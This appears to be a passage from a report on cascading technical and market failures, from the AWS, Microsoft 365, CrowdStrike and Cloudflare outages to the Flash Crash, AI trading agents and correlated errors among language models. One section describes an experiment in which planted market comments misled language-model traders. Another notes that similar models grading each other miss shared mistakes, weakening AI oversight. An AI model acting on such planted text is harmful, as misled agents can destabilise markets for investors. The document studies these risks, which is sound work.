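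The longest delays involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a "lease" on each physical server and must renew it by checking the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the early part of the outage. When the database returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which AWS called "congestive collapse".

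A program can work at full speed and achieve nothing. Suppose a manager can handle 100 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. If 2,000 arrive together, the manager completes 500 in time. The other 1,500 expire, and their senders submit new ones, which join the back of the queue. Unless the manager discards the expired requests, it spends the next 15 minutes on them, and the new ones expire before it reaches them.

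AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted the managers to clear their queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. That released a backlog of network settings for newly started servers. Some of those servers entered service before their settings arrived, so they alternately failed and passed health checks, although nothing was wrong with them. Automatic software kept removing and restoring them, which overloaded the checking system and caused it to withdraw more working capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off that automatic response at 9:36 a.m.

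Most programs that used DynamoDB's main address had no working substitute for it, and the recovery systems could not handle a whole region's delayed work at once. Because of these two weaknesses, three automatic responses prolonged the outage: the clean-up program, the repeated renewals and the health checks.

Some dependencies were also hard to see in advance. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data service, could not use one type of login in any region because the software looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue the recovery, a small example of the mutual dependence in Buldyrev's model. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

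The failure of AWS's support site resembles the false radar picture described earlier. The site moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information began to send invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system only if it failed to respond, so the invalid responses locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours, when many of them wanted to report a problem.

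### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft 365 users connect to their email and many other services through gateway servers. In July 2026, Microsoft updated the Windows software on those servers, and the update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a defect that made processes wait for one another to release a locked resource. Under heavy load, the waiting could exhaust a server's processor and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

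Microsoft has two independent gateway systems. About 15 hours before the main outage, a problem with Teams, its chat and meeting service, caused the software to automatically move Teams traffic onto the gateway that also handles email. Isolated servers started to fail in some regions, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, which Microsoft said had no effect on its own. If the remaining servers shared the work equally, each carried about 16% more than usual before the Teams traffic arrived.

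Servers stopped responding on 12 November as US traffic reached its daily peak. Automatic software sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then ran into the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If demand had stayed the same, the remaining servers would have faced at least five times their normal load. Boundaries between regions should have contained the failure, but Microsoft said "a separate issue" prevented this.

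Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but its final report (Microsoft, 2026) attributed it to planned maintenance. The company also said that the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the peak in demand were, even combined, within the normal operating range. If so, the gateway should have had enough spare capacity. As with the lines in Ohio, its true capacity was lower than its operators believed.

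Teams could switch between the two gateways, but Exchange Online, the email service, could use only one "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The backup gateway for Teams was therefore the only gateway for email, and Teams traffic sent through it used spare capacity that email needed.

Engineers took about three hours to diagnose the problem. They saw high load on the servers, which could have meant that more people were using the service. According to Information Age, they then found that overall traffic had not risen and that the load came from the servers that had dropped out. Restarting those servers did little at first because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again as soon as they came back. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, so its engineers wrote a new update to restore the earlier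 code. They began installing it at 7:20 a.m. UTC on 13 November and brought servers back in batches. The effects on users ended at 4:10 p.m., nearly 24 hours after they began, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

Early reports that the Outlook outage had lost no email were too optimistic. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, and their senders received failure notices. The outage also delayed the automatic removal of malicious messages and disrupted safety checks on web links. Some users may have seen an option to skip the check, which would have left them to judge without the usual help whether a link was safe.

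### Whether connection is to blame

Kolt and colleagues argue that greater interconnection makes it easier for risks to pass from one AI system to others. One objection to this as a general rule is that connection alone does not make a failure spread. The systems in all three cases had long been connected, and ordinary faults had stayed small.

Many connected systems kept working during the outages. FirstEnergy's lines were part of a grid that served most of eastern North America, and roughly nine-tenths of that grid's demand was unaffected. EC2 servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout the AWS outage, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still reach those copies. Most Teams users could still chat and hold meetings during the Microsoft outage.

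NERC, the body that set the grid's reliability standards, traced the blackout's causes to decisions and failures to act by the organisations involved. Its final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), called those causes preventable and added that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose".

The objection is correct, so people can often stop a failure from spreading without cutting the connection, by adding slack or changing an automatic response. The Ohio investigators estimated that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed, about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost in the blackout, would have prevented the wider failure. But operators would have had to know that something was wrong and be willing to cut off their own customers to protect customers elsewhere.

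Connection affects how much harm a mistake can do. Overgrown trees in Ohio could not have stopped trains in New York if the two places had been on separate grids. Connection can also hide a shortage of spare capacity, because several systems may depend on the same reserve. Teams and email each had enough capacity on their shared gateway under ordinary conditions. Neither service's own record would have shown what would happen when both needed the gateway at a peak, with some servers missing and a defect in the rest.

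The automatic responses are harder to judge, because most of them were sensible reactions to a small failure. A relay protects a line from damage, and rerouting hides a broken server from its users. Both rely on the rest of the system being able to take the extra load. In the ten-server example, the software always moves traffic away from failed servers, which is right when two are down but ruinous when three are.

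The three cases cannot show how often such responses do more harm than good. Rerouting prevents outages far more often than it causes them, but investigators write long reports about the outages it causes and seldom about those it prevents. Turning these responses off would probably cause many small failures to avoid a few large ones. A better rule would account for how much of the system has already failed. AWS is adding such a rule, which limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

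## Automated decision-makers that react to one another

The outages in Ohio, at AWS and at Microsoft all began with something broken, but feedback can do comparable damage even when every part works. For example, when a trading program sells shares, the sale lowers the price, and other programs respond by selling too.

Feedback can also be stabilizing. If enough traders buy whenever a price looks low, their purchases push it back up. Whether a fall grows or fades depends on whether it triggers more selling or more buying at the time.

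### How risk limits can deepen a fall

Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same shares, bought with $25 million of the fund's own money and $75 million of borrowed money. To protect the lender, each fund's software limits the value of its shares to four times the fund's own money.

Bad news then lowers the price by 2%. Each fund's holding is now worth $98 million, and because the debt is still $75 million, only $23 million belongs to the fund. The limit allows a holding of four times that, or $92 million, so each fund sells $6 million of shares. If every $60 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, those sales cause a second fall, which forces more sales.

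| Cause of the fall | Fall in price | Sales it forces across the ten funds |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 2.00% | $60.0 million |
| First round of sales | 1.00% | $27.6 million |
| Second round | 0.46% | $12.2 million |
| Third round | 0.20% | $5.3 million |
| All later rounds | 0.15% | $4.0 million |

All ten programs obeyed a reasonable rule, and the price still fell by 3.8%, nearly twice as far as the news alone would have taken it. A short formula gives almost the same answer if we ignore the fact that the funds' holdings shrink as they sell:

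total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

Here κ (kappa), the loop gain, is the further fall, in percent, that each 1% fall causes. It is 0.5 in the example, so the formula gives 4%. With a κ of 0.8, the same news would lower the price by 10%, and at 1 or above the formula sets no limit to the selling. κ would rise to 1 if there were twenty funds instead of ten, or if $30 million of sales were enough to lower the price by 1%. A fund could not work out κ from its own accounts, because κ depends on what the other funds hold and on who is willing to buy.

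### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Quantitative funds use computer models to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds lost heavily, although the US stock market ended the week slightly higher. An early version of the best-known study, by Khandani and Lo, cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% for the month to date.

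The published version, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used simulated trading strategies to work out when the selling took place. The simulations point to a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. Both bursts began with financial shares and with bets on two widely used measures, a company's book value relative to its share price and the momentum of its earnings.

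Khandani and Lo's explanation resembles the ten-fund example. Sales by one or more large funds lowered the value of similar portfolios, whose owners then cut their positions too. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell also temporarily withdrew some of their capital. With fewer buyers, each sale moved prices further, which raised κ when the funds needed it to fall. Prices rebounded sharply on 10 August, and funds that had already sold missed part of the recovery.

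Although the funds had built their models separately, similar holdings and similar limits on losses were enough to get them into trouble together. However, Khandani and Lo inferred the selling from market data without seeing the funds' own trades, and they call their conclusions conjectures. Managers also ordered at least some of the sales, so the loop probably involved people as well as software.

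### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash was much faster. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents their findings.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with prices already swinging that day, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The group set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

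High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, were among the first buyers. They soon began to resell contracts to one another. The regulators found that in the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund's program tried to sell more contracts.

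The same arithmetic applies as in the ten-fund example. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands *m* times before someone keeps it. Total volume then settles at 1 / (1 − 0.09*m*) times what it would have been without the program. Volume is 10% higher if *m* is 1, 82% higher if *m* is 5 and ten times as high if *m* is 10. If *m* is 12, volume grows without limit. The program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of that volume was the same contracts being resold.

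The E-mini fell 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Terrence Duffy (2010), head of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the Senate that the final 12.75-point drop, a little over 1%, took about half a second and involved the sale of only 1,100 contracts.

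That drop triggered an automatic safeguard, which stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades, so the programs had no new prices to react to. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

The pause covered one contract on one exchange. Elsewhere, falling prices continued to trigger stop-loss orders, which are orders to sell a share once its price drops to a chosen level. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

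### Rival explanations of the Flash Crash

The large sale cannot be the whole explanation. FOW reported that by 2:45 the mutual fund group had sold about 35,000 of the roughly 80,000 contracts sold by investors of its kind. Buyers of that kind had taken only about 50,000. The market data company Nanex went further and argued that the group never sent orders designed to trade immediately, but later researchers found that half of its orders were.

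Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trades of every E-mini account that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of buying and selling when prices fell, but slower market makers did change theirs. The two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The high-frequency traders' unchanged behaviour is what we would expect from feedback, because trading that does no harm in a calm market can prolong a crash.

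In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, just before the crash he placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, which made the supply of contracts look larger than it was. He later pleaded guilty. He had used the technique on many other days without causing a crash, so it may have weakened the market on 6 May but does not explain why that day was different.

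In a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argued that a breakdown in the links between markets could explain the crash. Traders called arbitrageurs normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which connects a seller in one market to buyers in all the others. If the arbitrageurs stop, a large seller has only local buyers, and the price drops further.

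The evidence is that prices for the same thing diverged just before they collapsed. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) gives the example of 3M shares, whose price on one exchange moved away from the rest right before the fall. The same happened with the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index, and with the 31 shares that fell furthest. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares that diverged first also crashed first. At the widest point, the E-mini was more than 1% cheaper than the fund, and the broken link between their prices may have cost the mutual fund group between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

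In the regulators' account, arbitrage played the opposite role, because arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures into shares. Both accounts can be right about different minutes. Arbitrage spreads a sale across more buyers, which helps as long as those buyers can absorb it. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and the divergence could be an early symptom of traders withdrawing everywhere and have had no effect of its own. Yueshen concedes that the true cause remains unknown.

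### Knight Capital in August 2012

The 2012 breakdown at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, shows that a severe automated failure need not spread. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers before the market opened on 1 August 2012, but missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. On the eighth server, the setting still switched on that function, which kept sending orders because it could not register that earlier ones had gone through.

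In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody treated them as alarms. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which left the old function active on all eight and made the problem worse. Hochstein fears an AI agent might similarly worsen a problem while trying to repair it.

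Knight's orders moved the prices of dozens of shares, which affected other investors. But the market as a whole did not crash, and the losses fell mainly on Knight and its owners, probably because few other firms held the same positions under the same limits. Most traders who took the other side of Knight's orders could profit, and their trades pushed prices back towards normal. In August 2007, by contrast, the funds that might have bought were under pressure to sell.

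### AI agents that manage savings

Large-scale data on trading by AI agents do not yet exist, so the evidence comes from official warnings and simulations. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned at a European Central Bank conference in June 2026 that if many firms use agents with similar training and data, the agents could "amplify volatility in stress" by all reacting to a shock in the same way (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). This is a reasoned concern from an official whose job includes looking for such risks, and she did not say it had happened.

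*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) presents the most detailed simulation. Each client has an agent that forms a view of the market, proposes a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve their holdings once a client's portfolio has dropped more than 15% from its peak. The agents check these rules every day and trade at once, and clients consult them more often after large market moves.

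Kohli derives the same multiplier as in the ten-fund example, 1 / (1 − κ), and breaks κ into parts:

κ = π × ε × α × λ / *D*

In this formula, α is the share of the market that agents manage, π is the fraction of that share under an automatic selling rule, and ε is the amount sold under that rule for each unit fall in price. λ / *D* is the effect of a sale on the price, which is smaller in a deeper market. Setting κ to 1 gives a critical share, α* = *D* / (π × ε × λ), above which selling and price falls would reinforce each other without limit.

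The full simulation did not reach that threshold under its main assumptions. The formula assumes that doubling sales doubles the effect on price. The simulation uses a rule that fits real trading better. Under that rule, doubling the effect takes four times the sales, so each further round of selling lowers the price less.

Kohli calibrated the model with daily returns on 20 large US stocks between 1990 and 2022 and with survey data on which AI providers people use. The similarity between the agents' views comes from an experiment by Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Kohli assumed a range of values for the share of the market that agents manage.

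The main measure is the agents' own five-day effect on the market, taken at the level exceeded only in the worst 1% of periods. It rose from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. At each market share, the agents' effect was about one and a half to two times that of traditional automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the danger.

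In Kohli's simulations of real crises, agents managing 10% of the market made the 2020 crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper. They made the 2008 crash about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and started buying again before prices bottomed out. The agents were therefore most harmful in sudden falls.

Three changes together cut the main measure by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients: the agents spread large trades over five days, used different risk limits from one another, and faced a cap on their combined trading in times of stress.

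The main measure is 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another that appears to use the same settings, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute levels. The multiplier κ also mattered little, since an index built to forecast the agents' effect did equally well without it.

The reassuring result about the threshold depends on how far other traders retreat under stress. In one test, Kohli let a sale move prices by up to three times the usual amount. One of three simulated economies collapsed, although all three survived with the safeguards in place. Buyers did retreat in 2007 and 2010, so this case deserves more attention than a footnote to a table. The model also omits traders who might profit by anticipating the agents, and its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models.

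### Whether better-informed or more varied agents steady markets

Ross and colleagues used language models to test an objection to Breeden, that better-informed agents should make markets calmer because they will notice when a price is wrong and trade against the error. Their market had a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were language models that received an estimate of the true value.

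When the information was good, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. This held for all three models tested, and the model that traded most aggressively against pricing errors kept the price closest.

Ross and colleagues then gave every language model eight comments per round, each claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling the models to use a lower one. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three by general benchmarks, did worst. Only 42% of its orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were ordinary market chatter.

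The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, since random traders read nothing and cannot be misled. People who read the same eight comments might also have sold. Each simulated market contained only one model, and no trader specialised in betting against false news. The experiment does show that information steadies a market only while it is accurate, and that traders who all act on it can do more harm than traders who ignore it.

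The other common reply is that variety protects markets. Kohli's results support this for risk limits but not for AI providers. Giving agents different limits cut the main measure by 52%, while dividing clients equally among ten providers made almost no difference. A change in an agent's opinions mostly moves money from one share to another, whereas a risk limit can make the agent sell all its shares at once. Having several providers did help when one provider's model went wrong, because fewer clients received the error.

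Even varied limits can fail to prevent a bank run. Banks lend out most of what depositors give them, so one customer's withdrawal makes it riskier for the rest to stay. Imagine 100 depositors whose AI agents each withdraw once a certain number of others have done so. If that limit is ten for every agent, nine early withdrawals lead to no more, but a tenth would make all the others withdraw. Now suppose the limits range from zero for the first agent and one for the second up to 99 for the last. The first agent withdraws unprompted, which triggers the second, then the third, until everyone has withdrawn. If the second agent's limit were two instead of one, the run would stop after a single withdrawal. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this pattern in 1978, using rioters instead of depositors.

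AI agents could make a real bank run faster. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. People made those decisions, so the case shows how quickly deposits can move but not how agents would behave. Software that watches every account overnight might act sooner. It might also check whether a balance is insured and leave it in place if so, which frightened people do not always do. That would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, because insurance did not cover most of its deposits.

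The same questions arise outside finance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents a thought experiment from the Fraunhofer research organisation in Germany. In it, AI agents trade electricity on a smart grid, a power network that uses data and software to match supply with demand. One risk is that the agents follow one another and make prices volatile. Another is that different kinds of agents interact and produce chaotic prices, which is a further reason to doubt that variety among agents always stabilises markets.

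As a simple example of herding, suppose agents control 100,000 home batteries that each draw 5 kilowatts while charging. A forecast shows that electricity will be cheapest at 2 a.m., so all of them start then and add 500 megawatts of demand, about the output of a medium-sized power station. The price jumps, and the next night they all choose 3 a.m. If each battery needs an hour to charge, spreading the start times evenly over four hours would cut the extra demand to 125 megawatts. Without staggered charging, the grid would be harder to protect than the E-mini market was, because an operator cannot stop the flow of electricity for five seconds while buyers return.

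## Shared models and errors made everywhere at once

On the first night in the smart-grid example, all 100,000 batteries started charging together because they read the same forecast. They were not reacting to one another, so cutting every link between them would not have prevented the surge. In this kind of failure, a faulty file or model may travel far from its source, but whether a system fails depends on what it runs, not on what its neighbours do.

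### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Changes to the program itself go out in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. In 2024 neither precaution applied to the small files that tell the program which new attack techniques to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one of those files crashed computers around the world:

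1. In February 2024, a new version of the program introduced a type of file with 21 fields. The program's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. Tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never looked for a 21st value. The first files that CrowdStrike sent to customers did the same.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that did require a particular value in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved it because the checker also assumed that there would be 21 values.
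4. Each computer looked for the missing value, read past the end of the list in its memory and crashed. The program runs in the core of Windows, so the whole operating system went down with it.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*). The file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, or Windows machines that were offline during those 78 minutes. The hospital and airline computers crashed because each had received the same file, not because one crash caused another.

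### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of many websites. ThousandEyes (2025) reported that Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 disrupted X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services. The outage came from a file used by a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The file lists the traits, or features, that the model considers. Cloudflare rebuilds it every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because bots change their tactics quickly.

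Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that builds the file retrieved a list of columns without specifying a database. The change gave it access to a second database, so it returned duplicates. The file normally lists about 60 features, and the duplicates took it past 200, the most the traffic software had reserved memory for. The software had no way to handle the error and crashed. Customers' sites began to return error pages within half an hour of the change.

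Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real people. This was a cognitive consequence, because the sites were using false information about who was visiting.

The engineers at first wrongly suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had the new permissions at that point, so good and bad files alternated. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and sent out an old one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The common-cause failure then led to a smaller load failure when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard.

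### Why a hundred judges can be worth three

Both companies' files caused crashes, which people notice. A shared model can also give the same wrong answer everywhere while every system keeps running. People usually guard against wrong answers by asking several judges and averaging their opinions. A short formula shows how much protection this gives.

Suppose each of *n* judges makes an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of their total error has *n* terms of *s*², one for each judge, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

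*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Adding judges reduces the error that comes from their individual mistakes, because those mistakes cancel out, but it leaves the error they share unchanged.

With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is *s*²(0.3 + 0.7/100), or 0.307*s*². About 3.3 independent judges (1/0.307) would give the same variance. If one valuer typically misjudges the price of a house by £20,000, the average of 100 independent valuers would typically be out by £2,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be out by about £11,100.

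| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the last 90 judges add about as much information as half of one independent judge.

### How similar the errors of language models are

In the largest study so far, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures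 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. Buying from several providers may therefore protect institutions less as models improve.

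Similar errors are a particular problem when one model grades another, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Two later studies measured the formula's *r* directly, rather than agreement on wrong answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 questions.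 The expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Copies of one model make even more similar errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model, averaged over several model families. Ten such agents provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A prediction market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

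Researchers disagree about how much of this reflects a shared flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. Some choices make the excess almost disappear. For example, suppose two unrelated models each get 10% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard. Each model is wrong half the time overall, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 25% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 41%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.64 solely because some questions are harder than others.

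Kohli allowed for difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, and found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the lost accuracy on the main set of questions. But the questions that divide people are not necessarily the ones that are hard for a model. The cause of the correlation matters for choosing a remedy, since replacing a provider will not help if the questions are simply hard. For someone relying on a panel of judges, the formula's discouraging result is the same whatever the cause. The exact figures will be out of date, because the models in these studies are at least a generation behind the best ones now on sale.

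### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Correlated errors can also harm competitors when nobody averages anything. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is an algorithm that each firm does better to adopt, whatever its rival does, even though both end up worse off than if they had kept their recruiters.

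For example, say three people apply, two equally strong and one weak. The recruiters tend to rank the weak applicant in a different position than the algorithm does.

| | Weak applicant first | Weak applicant second | Weak applicant last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's recruiter | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Shared algorithm | 10% | 45% | 45% |

The algorithm is better, since its first choice is strong 90% of the time and a recruiter's only 80%. Working through the possible orders gives a firm's chance of hiring a strong applicant:

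| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 74% | 72% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 82% | 72.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and their success rate falls from 74% to 72.5%. The firm that hires second is worse off because its rival has already hired the algorithm's first choice. It has to take the second choice, who is weak 45% of the time. Its own recruiter would have assessed the two remaining candidates afresh and chosen the weak one only 36% of the time. But a firm does not know in advance whether it will hire first or second, and the algorithm raises its success rate by ten percentage points if it hires first and lowers it by nine if it hires second.

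The losses in this example and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are small. In one of theirs, the people hired are worth about 4% less in total. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect vanishes if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, and it never occurs under one standard model of ranking. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that in a more general version, where no hire has negative value, firms choosing selfishly always achieve at least half the best possible total value. They call this reassuring, but the guarantee is weak because it still permits the loss of half the value. Firms can also avoid some of the harm by accounting for competition for the top names instead of simply following the list. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds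 that this can greatly improve results.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the analysis to many firms and to applicants with their own preferences. Sharing an algorithm looks worse for firms in this setting than it did with only two firms. When many firms judge independently, an applicant gets a job if any one of them rates her highly enough. Her best score out of many is a reliable guide to her ability, so almost everyone hired is strong. With a shared algorithm, one unlucky score counts against her at every firm.

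The result is more favourable for applicants. Anyone who passes the shared algorithm gets an offer from every firm and can take the job she likes most. Firms still fill the same number of places, so the algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. It also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications, because each application is no longer a separate chance of an offer. Peng and Garg do not consider an algorithm biased against a particular group. If firms shared such an algorithm, it could spread the bias to every employer.

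Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with 60 real résumés and 20 language models. As predicted, when all the simulated firms used one model, the firms did worst and applicants got jobs they liked better. The firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their accuracy mattered more than variety.

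Another of their simulations supports the older worry that every employer will reject the same people. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its list, whether or not that filled its places. Even with 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job. The two results differ because Peng and Garg's firms lower their standards until every place is filled, while these firms invited the same people. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on how scarce applicants are.

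### Shared AI providers in finance

Banks and funds are exposed both to a shared service stopping and to the same wrong judgement being made everywhere. In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that relying on a few providers of AI models and cloud computing could expose institutions to the same risks even when they use AI for different tasks.

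If a bank uses a model to assess borrowers and a fund uses the same model for research, an outage at the provider would interrupt both uses, but a flaw in how the model assesses borrowers would affect only the bank. Splitting work between providers is a good remedy for outages but only a partial one for errors, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. The study recommends closer oversight of critical providers, which is also likely to help more with outages than with shared errors.

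*Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said that most uses so far involve limited autonomy. The figure counts banks that use a model to draft emails along with those that use one to approve loans, and it does not show how many depend on the same provider. The ECB study calls for better data on AI use, and until supervisors have it, nobody can reliably estimate *r* for the banking system.

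### The outages of November 2026

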